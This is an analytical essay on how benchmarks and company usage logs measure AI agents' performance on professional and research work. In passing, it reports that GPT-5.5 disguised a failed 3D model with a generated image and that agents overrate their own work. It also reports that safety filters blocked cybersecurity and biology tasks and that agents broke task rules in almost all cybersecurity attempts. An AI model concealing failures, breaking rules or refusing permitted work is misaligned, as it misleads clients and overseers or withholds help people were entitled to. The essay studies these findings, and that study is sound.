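A program can check whether a code repair passes its tests, but a person has to judge whether a legal brief is convincing or an advertisement looks professional. Several groups have therefore asked people to compare finished work by AI systems with that of professionals. The two best-known comparisons give very different results. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index.

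### Work from 44 occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on work from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote the tasks. OpenAI, which created the test, says each of the 1,320 tasks is based on a real piece of work, such as a legal brief, an engineering blueprint or a nursing care plan. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and computer chips, says many of the tasks take a person several hours.

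The model receives instructions and up to 38 reference files, and produces a finished piece of work. Expert graders compare it with a professional's version without knowing which is which. The score is the share of tasks on which the model's version wins or ties.

Because ties count in the AI's favour, a model equal to the experts would score above 50%. If graders called 20% of comparisons a tie and split the rest evenly, the score would be 60%. The best model at launch in September 2025 tied with or beat the experts on about 48% of tasks, according to Snorkel AI, so it was still somewhat behind.

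Scores have risen quickly since. Buntz (2025), in *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5*, gives OpenAI's figure of 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.3%, according to Mint's *ChatGPT GPT-5.5 vs Claude Opus 4.7 vs Gemini 3.1 Pro*. At that score, graders prefer the professional's work on about one task in seven. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reports that GPT-5.6, released in July, did better overall, although the gains varied between kinds of work.

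The graders often disagree. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, experts agreed on only 71% of comparisons in a subset of the tasks. Graders consider style, format and relevance as well as correctness, so some of this disagreement is probably a matter of taste.

GDPval can show that a model handles many kinds of work, but because it averages 30 tasks per occupation, it gives only a rough idea of how good the model is in any one occupation.

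### Whole freelance projects

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) used larger pieces of work that freelancers had already been paid to do. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the researchers collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork and kept 240. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. They took the freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9 hours, and the median price was $200.

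One client wanted a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company and supplied only a recording of the voiceover. Another wanted a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with a differently shaped stone, and realistic pictures of it in two colours of gold.

Three trained evaluators judge whether the AI's work meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's, so that a reasonable client would accept it. The majority decides whether a project passes. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

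Scale Labs reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% on GDPval. High agreement was easy to reach, though, because almost every project failed when the test was new. Two people who each rejected a random 97% of projects would agree about 94% of the time.

When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports mid-2026 rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The best model tested therefore still fails about 84% of projects. Fable 5 passed fewer than 40 projects, so its rate has a 95% interval of about 12% to 21% from chance alone.

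Part of the rise comes from better conditions for the agents. The original agents had a budget of $30 per project, while the newer ones had $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. The Center for AI Safety added this critic because agents tend to overrate their own work.

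An automation rate of 15.8% may still be too low to save much time. Suppose a freelancer needs 11.5 hours for a project and one hour to check an agent's version, and has to start from scratch if the agent fails. Trying the agent first saves time on average only if it succeeds more than 8.7% of the time (1/11.5). Using Fable 5 would cut the average from 11.5 hours to 10.7, while using GPT-5.5 would raise it to 11.8. On a five-hour task where the agent succeeds 85% of the time, the same method would cut the average to 1.75 hours. Failed work may be partly usable, which would lower all of these averages.

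### Why the two results differ so much

The gap isn't due to testing different models, since two of OpenAI's models have scores on both:

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Best system at launch, autumn 2025 | about 48% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

The freelance projects are longer, but length explains little of the gap. Suppose a typical GDPval task takes a person four hours. GPT-5.5 would still complete about 62% of 11.5-hour tasks if its chance of success fell with length as in Ord's half-life model. The Center for AI Safety also grouped the Remote Labor Index projects by how long they took the freelancers, and found that agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with length.

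For that reason, the Center for AI Safety decided not to calculate time horizons from its results. Transcribing music may take a skilled person little time, yet agents can't do it well. In minutes, agents can finish some digital art or programming work that would take a person hours.

GDPval's graders state a preference and the Remote Labor Index's evaluators decide whether to accept the work, but both benchmarks count the AI as successful if its work is at least as good as a professional's. The scoring rules therefore explain less of the difference in results than they seem to. Acceptance is probably the stricter test for projects with many parts. A client would reject an otherwise excellent set of architectural drawings if one file were missing, whereas a grader comparing two reports may prefer the one with a small fault if the other has a larger one. If a project had five parts and each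 were acceptable 85% of the time, independently of the others, all five would be acceptable in only 44% of projects.

Every project in the freelance test also comes with the files needed to complete it. However, a GDPval task specifies the result closely, while the tree-care advertisement requires the agent to invent the story, characters and drawings.

The kind of work probably matters most. Many of the freelance projects require an agent to use 3D, video or audio software and to notice flaws in its own work. Scale Labs found that agents' early successes were mostly in sound effects, image generation, report writing and data retrieval, which require less of this. Among the failures, 45.6% involved amateurish quality, 35.7% incomplete work, 17.6% technical faults such as corrupt files, and 14.8% inconsistencies, such as a house that changed shape between views. Some projects had more than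 one problem.

An agent can also hide a failure. In a bathroom redesign project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it had made the picture with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen.

An evaluator can catch this only by opening the model in the right program. The Center for AI Safety also built an automatic judge to do that, and adjusted it to match human decisions on older AI models. But it accepted far more of the newer models' projects than human evaluators did: 17.9% compared with 6.25% for GPT-5.5, and 18.8% compared with 8.33% for Opus 4.8. It still ranked the models much as people did, so it could help developers compare versions, but it couldn't show a client how much usable work to expect. It missed faults that mattered to people who would use the work, as did the tests that passed repairs maintainers later rejected.

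Neither score estimates how many jobs AI could do. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on these tests to correlate with practical usefulness, but note that the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained. The Remote Labor Index leaves out any project that requires talking to the client, which is part of a freelancer's job.

### Sudden or gradual improvement

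An average score can rise because a model suddenly gets much better at a few kinds of work or because it gets slightly better at everything. Suppose an office has 100 regular tasks. The average success rate rises by seven points if the rate on ten tasks jumps from 20% to 90% and the rest stay the same, or if the rate on every task rises by seven points. In the first case, the people who do those ten tasks may find much of their work automated within a year, while in the second, everyone gets a somewhat better assistant.

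Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, looked for these two patterns in more than 6,000 tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in their jobs. They collected over 60,000 evaluations of AI performance from experienced workers, about ten per task. They found mostly gradual, broad progress and little evidence of sudden jumps in narrow groups of tasks.

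The finding applies to text-based tasks that a language model could plausibly do, which excludes much of the Remote Labor Index. A model's performance on tasks that require 3D software might well improve suddenly once it can operate that software. But for written work, the finding suggests that a rise in a model's average score usually means some improvement in most kinds of task.

Gains on GDPval also seem somewhat related to what people use AI for. OpenAI grouped the tasks by company department and compared GPT-5.6's improvement on each department's tasks with the growth in that department's use of OpenAI's strongest models. The correlation across 19 departments was 0.34, which is too weak, with so few departments, to rule out chance.

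### When the agent has to find the information

In November 2026, SemiAnalysis published a harder test called GDPx. According to Under30CEO, the firm objects that GDPval's prompts supply every detail the model needs, when finding those details is a large part of most jobs. In the supplier request, for example, a GDPval-style task might provide the suppliers' prices and ask for a comparison, while a GDPx-style task might require the agent to find earlier prices and delivery problems in years of company files.

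In one GDPx task, an investment fund buys about 62% of a snack company for $880 million. The agent has to find the relevant facts in roughly 2,000 files, as a junior employee would.

The test has 206 tasks, according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini 4 Carbon sfiora Claude Opus 5.5 ma costa un terzo*. Fourteen start-ups that sell training data to AI developers wrote the tasks, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. They cover 11 fields, including chip design, finance, law, biology and software engineering. SemiAnalysis chose fields where it expects AI to earn the most money soonest, and left out others such as government and insurance. Agents normally have a limit of eight hours per task, which is not an estimate of how long a person would need.

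These were the five best results:

| Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12.0% | $51.41 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10.9% | $16.29 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% | $53.99 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 9.0% | not listed |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.5% | not listed |

Each score is an average over three attempts, with every field weighted equally. Menow's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT* reports that some fields use pass-or-fail marking and others a continuous score. A GDPx score therefore measures success against each task's own criteria, while a GDPval score measures how often a model matches a professional. Because of this difference, the gap between 85% and 12% doesn't show how much harder it is to work without a complete prompt.

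Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. Without these two fields, Opus 5.5 would average about 14.7%. The zeros mean that no agent met the standard, but they don't measure how close any agent came to it.

Safety filters also affected the results, because some models block requests about cybersecurity or biology, and a blocked task counts as a failure. When SemiAnalysis left out those two fields and a third that tests whether models follow rules, GPT-6 Astra moved into first place. This narrower ranking is a better guide to general ability, but the full one is more useful to someone who needs work in cybersecurity or biology, since a blocked model can't help with it. In the rule-following tests, agents broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity attempts.

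### Research that has to satisfy researchers

In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two nearly tie on Epoch AI's composite index of benchmark scores.

The models did best on an analysis of a data centre, where two Claude models performed at the level of a contractor. On research tasks, they tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, the same weakness that led the Center for AI Safety to add a separate critic.

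A report can meet most of the grader's criteria and still not be good enough to publish, so the average score can be about 82% even though no task was up to standard. The employee who has to finish the report may save time if finding its faults takes less work than writing the report from scratch.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which Kirgis and colleagues published in July 2026, separates engineering from research more clearly. They gave agents two research questions from other scientists' unpublished studies, so the agents couldn't have learned the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but those scientists reviewed the results and rejected both. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, but the outcome fits METR's finding that agents could finish designing new AI evaluations but produced designs its researchers considered useless.

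### The budget at which people become better value

The comparisons so far give each agent one set budget. But an agent that does better than a person for $100 may do worse for $10,000, because it stops finding improvements sooner. METR (2026) therefore proposes measuring an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget.

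Suppose a company wants to make a program faster, and a person can achieve a 1% speed-up for every $2,500. An agent achieves its first 1% for $500, but each further $1,000 adds only 0.2%. With $4,500, both would achieve 1.8%, so the agent's expenditure horizon is $4,500.

The company should switch from the agent to a person after the first $500 rather than spend the whole $4,500 on the agent, because another $1,000 would then buy 0.2% from the agent and 0.4% from a person. Using the agent first saves $2,000, since a person would have charged $2,500 for the same first 1%. METR considers this saving a somewhat better measure of an agent's economic value, but finds the expenditure horizon easier to explain and estimate.

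Even if an agent is good value at first, running it again doesn't replace hiring a person. METR explains this by comparing improvements to apples on a tree. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks those apples quickly and cheaply, but few are left for a second run.

METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on eight graphics processors. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two of the most successful contributors about six of their records, which had taken an average of 24 hours each and produced a total speed-up of 9.8%. Combining this with an AI model's estimates for the other records, METR estimated that each 1% speed-up took about 16 hours of work, or $2,500 at $150 an hour.

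Six AI models then started from a record of 85.56 seconds, set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 each for model use and computing. METR found that the apparent progress by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 was only random variation in training times, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons from $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speed-up of about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%.

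The contest's maintainer also judged this work and would have accepted about 70% of the two best models' ideas. The accepted ideas accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's, leaving usable gains of roughly 0.9% and 0.5%. The maintainer rejected some changes because they worked only for the contest's exact target. GPT-5.5 made one improvement that the maintainer particularly liked, a faster way of loading data, but most of its roughly 650 attempts were small adjustments to settings.

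The dollar figures depend heavily on what an improvement would cost a person. METR recalculated them for two other assumptions, and dividing each expenditure horizon by the assumed cost gives the speed-up at that point:

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Opus 4.8 | Speed-up | GPT-5.5 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
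| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

METR argues that the speed-up should change less than the budget when the assumed cost changes, and so stay fairly stable. It is stable between $2,500 and $10,000, because the agents had already made most of their gains by $2,500. But at $1,000 it is more than 80% lower than at $2,500, because a person overtakes the agents before they make their main gains.

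The true human cost is probably above $2,500. One contributor spent about 500 additional hours over the year thinking about the contest and discussing ideas, or roughly 28 hours for each of 18 records. Counting that time would lengthen the agents' expenditure horizons. A more efficient harness might also lengthen them, since experiments made up 70% to 90% of most runs' costs, although METR doubts this would change the results dramatically.

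Even the highest of the main estimates, $3,300, is small next to the roughly $250,000 of human work that METR estimates went into the contest by April 2026. The agents also started from code that included some improvements by AI, which left fewer easy ones to find. The measure applies only to agents working alone on tasks with a single number to improve. A contributor who used an agent to search for small gains and spent the time saved on larger ideas might do better than either would alone, but METR didn't test this.

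## Records of agents at work inside companies

Unlike benchmark designers, employees who hand work to an agent often don't write clear instructions or choose tasks that somebody can score. In 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic published measurements of how their own staff use agents, and these come closest to showing how much an agent finishes in one run when nobody has prepared the task for it. They mostly cover software and AI research, and each company was measuring its own product.

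### OpenAI's success rates

OpenAI published its first figures in September. It sorted the tasks its researchers had given to coding agents by the estimated time a person would need. It then used an AI agent to judge whether each task had succeeded, and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build its infrastructure or manage projects.

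Success rates generally rose between January and July, but in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, a person had stepped in at least once, so those weren't single runs. OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That definition allows any amount of human steering and requires no minimum success rate, so meeting it is weak evidence of how long the system can work in a single run.

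In November, OpenAI published the rates at which agents finished tasks on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated during those months. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026), stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise.

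Agents' total running time has grown even faster. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day in October, 11 times as much as in May. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so each researcher's agents ran for about 46 hours a day in total. The total exceeds 24 hours because researchers run several agents in parallel, so it is a poor guide to the length of any one run. More than two thirds of the researchers had daily peaks of at least four agents.

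### Differences between kinds of work

Success depended heavily on what the agent had to do. These rates combine figures from OpenAI's November report, from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and from a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026):

| Work | Scope | Success rate |
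|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | single task | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | single task | 72% |
| Communication | broad category | 69% |
| Analysis | broad category | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | broad category | 43% |
| Launching training runs | single task | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | single task | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | single task | 25% |

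Inference and serving code runs finished models for users. A plausible reason for the low rate is that this code has to fit into a large existing system and run fast, while monitoring a training run mostly means reading its output and noticing when something looks wrong. The rates also don't compare tasks of equal length, which may contribute to the difference.

Each task has only one label, so the table shows the range of work done across runs but not whether any single run combined several kinds. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that engineering or coding made up more than a quarter of the work that employees in business functions did with Codex, and this figure has the same limitation. An accountant might want a program that reconciles two sets of accounts, along with a write-up of the differences. These would add to the same total whether the accountant requested both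 in one run or asked for the program on Monday and the write-up on Tuesday.

Agents played a small part in deciding what to do. High-level planning made up a minimal share of their output in OpenAI's September data. In interviews for the November report, researchers credited people with the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers working on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. According to Infobae, one told OpenAI that the main idea was their own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers also complained of "AI slop", and TechRadar notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. This fits METR's finding that models do worse on tasks that require judgement.

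### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google

Google DeepMind released its own figures in October. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI hasn't significantly sped up the company's AI research from end to end, although it is automating some parts. The release also included a chart of success rates by task length, similar to OpenAI's but covering only one period.

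In November the writer Ramez Naam used the two companies' charts in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to argue that time horizons based on benchmarks are far too long for real work. He found that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

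For comparison, he converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into 80% horizons with the rule of thumb described earlier. The estimates were roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long as its figure, and roughly six hours for Google, 41 times as long as its figure. He adds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than such extrapolations predict.

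The longer figures in this comparison are extrapolated. The 80% horizon that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview, about four hours, is 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI and 27 times the one for Google. Newer models probably have longer horizons, so the true multiples may lie between these two and Naam's.

The choice of an 80% success rate also matters a great deal. OpenAI's two published rates for each month are enough for a rough check, if the typical task in each band lies near its middle on a logarithmic scale, at 2.8 and 5.7 hours. A logistic curve like METR's, drawn through those points, gives these horizons:

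| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon for October matches Naam's, but partly by luck, because his includes an adjustment that this one doesn't. It is also sensitive to small changes in the success rate on longer tasks. If agents had completed 37% of those tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be about 10 minutes, and if they had completed 33%, it would be about 24 minutes. The 50% horizon would change by only about five minutes in either case.

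Between March and October the 80% horizon grew by less than a third, which supports Naam's point about slow growth. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, compared with a little over four months on METR's tasks. Agents at OpenAI therefore got better at long tasks nearly as fast as the benchmarks suggest, while still failing many short ones. Two points per month are too few to establish a growth rate firmly, but the size of Naam's gap does depend on the success rate he chose. At 50%, METR's lower bound of 16 hours for Mythos Preview is only about seven times OpenAI's figure.

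### Which way the errors run

In METR's own comparison, people who know a project work 5 to 18 times faster than the outsiders whose times METR uses. If OpenAI's time estimates refer to its own staff, a 16-minute task might take an outsider between 80 minutes and almost five hours. Naam's 33-fold gap would then shrink to about two- to sevenfold, and the 41-fold gap at Google to about two- to eightfold. Naam acknowledges this objection but puts the difference between insiders and outsiders at no more than tenfold. A tenfold difference would leave gaps of about threefold and fourfold.

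The correction depends on whose working time the estimates describe. OpenAI's estimates could also be too long, as the language models' predictions for WeirdML may have been. In that case, agents' real horizon is shorter than 16 minutes and the gap is wider than Naam thinks.

An agent's success rate can hide or exaggerate its progress when researchers change which tasks they delegate. Suppose an agent completes 60% of routine tasks and 20% of difficult ones of the same length, and researchers delegate equal numbers of each. Its success rate is 40%. Six months later it completes 70% and 30%, but researchers now trust it more, and four out of five tasks they delegate are difficult. Its success rate falls to 38%, although it has improved at both kinds of task. If researchers instead learn to keep the tasks it is likely to fail, the rate rises without any improvement in the agent. Both effects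 probably influence OpenAI's figures, and nobody has published enough data to show which is larger. At any given time, researchers are unlikely to delegate many tasks they expect an agent to fail, so the rates are probably higher than they would be for all research tasks of the same length.

Vague or impossible requests lower the measured success rate, and they shorten the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon. If 10% of requests are impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. With the slope that fits OpenAI's March figures, this halves the 80% horizon and shortens the 50% horizon by a fifth. If 20% are impossible, the agent can't reach 80% at any length. Naam is right to adjust for such requests when comparing an agent with a benchmark, because benchmark designers try to remove them. Someone planning how much work to delegate shouldn't adjust, because unclear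 requests are part of the job.

The AI agent that judges success also makes errors, and their effect depends on the true success rate. Suppose it accepts 90% of good work and 30% of bad work. A measured rate of 46% would correspond to a true rate of only 27%, because most of the work is bad and the judge accepts 30% of it. But a measured rate of 80% would correspond to a true rate of 83%, because the judge would wrongly reject slightly more work than it wrongly accepts. A judge like this makes agents look much better at long tasks and slightly worse at short ones. It could inflate OpenAI's headline figure of 46% and make Naam's 16 minutes a little too short.

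Those error rates are invented, but the Center for AI Safety's automatic judge of freelance projects was also too lenient. OpenAI excludes tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably also raises its success rates, since the outcome is hardest to establish for open-ended work, where models tend to do worse.

The correction for insiders' speed could be the largest of these, and it narrows the gap, so Naam's multiples of 33 and 41 probably exaggerate how much worse agents do at work than on benchmarks. His figures of 16 and nine minutes are more useful as a practical guide. They are rough estimates of how long a task can be, in the companies' own estimates of human time, if a researcher wants agents to finish four out of five.

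### How long Anthropic's agents work before a person steps in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports data on a different quantity, the time an agent works before it stops. It covers turns in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A turn begins when the agent starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th-percentile turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic warns against comparing these figures directly with METR's horizons, which measure how long tasks take humans. A faster model, for example, does the same work in shorter turns.

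Turn length also depends on what people ask for. Most requests to a coding agent are small, so a median of 45 seconds reflects the size of the requests at least as much as the limits of the agent. Anthropic found that the longest turns lengthened smoothly, without jumps when it released new models. It takes this as a sign that existing models could already work independently for longer than people let them. Growing trust and more ambitious requests would explain a smooth rise, but so would improvements to the software around the model.

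Agents often end turns themselves. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. These were the most common reasons it stopped:

| Reason | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
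| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Nearly a quarter of the stops were therefore requests for access or approval. An agent that stops because it lacks a password hasn't reached the limit of its ability, and a user could have prevented many of these stops by setting up the task differently. Other stops are desirable. In the supplier request, for example, an agent that asks whether "best" means cheapest or fastest will have a shorter turn than one that guesses, but is more likely to write to the right firm.

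New users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong, so a long session may contain several runs with corrections between them.

Agents used inside Anthropic needed less human help over time. In a study of 200,000 internal transcripts (OwnYourAI hosts a copy of the study), the longest chain of consecutive tool calls in each transcript averaged 9.8 calls in February 2025 and 21.2 in August. From August to December, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, and Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled.

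METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) points out that when one agent starts another, its instructions can look like messages typed by a person in the logs. Counting them as human interventions would make agents seem to need more help than they do. METR checked 100 messages from its most advanced user and found no obvious mistakes of this kind, but such mistakes could become more common as more people use agents to direct other agents.

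According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Code succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended problems by May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. This figure cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, because Anthropic groups sessions by how open-ended the problem is instead of by human time, and an open-ended problem can be short. A Claude model judges a session successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections, so a successful session may still include the user's answers to the agent's questions.

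Anthropic has also estimated the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude did not work with full autonomy in any of the areas Anthropic measured. The 26% is a share of work, with each task weighted by the time a person would need. It is not a success rate and can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%.

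Anthropic's logs contain less information about the variety of tasks. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls that customers' own programs make through its service, and no other field accounts for more than a few percent. Long coding tasks involve many calls, so this figure overstates software's share of tasks. Anthropic also can't reliably group these calls into sessions, so it can't tell how many kinds of work a customer's agent combines in one run.

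### Celebrated long runs

Companies also publicise individual runs far longer than those typical in their logs. In her survey of AI progress, *AI is now building AI twice as fast*, Luisa Rodriguez cites Anthropic's statement from late 2025 that Claude could work on its own for more than 30 hours, building an entire chat application similar to Slack.

By that description, the work was a single run of at least 30 hours. At the start of that autumn, only one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted more than 25 minutes, and this run was at least 72 times as long as that. The account omits several facts that would help in judging the run, including how many agents took part, how many attempts failed before this one, and how well the finished application worked. If Anthropic tried 20 times and described the best result, such a run would be possible but unusual. The 30 hours are also the agent's running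 time, so they can't be read as a time horizon.

Mathematical proofs are harder to classify. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* reports that an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for roughly nine decades. The result is strong evidence of the model's mathematical ability. But the article doesn't give the number of runs or the amount of human steering, so readers can't tell whether the proof came from one long run, a parallel search or a steered project.

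The distinction matters because a search can succeed even if almost every run fails. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of finding a proof, 5,000 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of finding at least one. A proof checker can then identify a correct proof. An agent with the same success rate would be nearly useless to someone who could run it only once and had no way to check the answer.

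Work on a proof may also continue after the run that produced it. In October, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model, with computer-checkable versions of many of the proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI. It made further corrections later that month. Such a collection is the result of review and repair, even if a model wrote each first draft in one run.

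In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 97% of the gap in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The 800 hours are the total for agents that worked in parallel and shared their findings, so each run may have been much shorter.

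Human time can mislead in the same way. Also in April, Claude produced more than 800 fixes for one class of errors in Anthropic's software. The engineer in charge estimated that this work would have taken a person four years. At 250 working days a year, that is about a day and a quarter per fix. If the fixes were largely separate, METR's rule for divisible work would count this as a task of about ten hours done 800 times, not as a four-year task.

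A less famous case is better evidence of how long and varied one run can be. A routine software upgrade at Anthropic had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little more than some text about the incident. Claude examined the running jobs, tested one setting at a time until it found the one responsible, reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, compared with two or three days for a person. Each stage depended on the one before, so several people couldn't simply have split up the work. But Anthropic chose the example, and by its own count about one in four sessions on problems this open-ended didn't clearly succeed.
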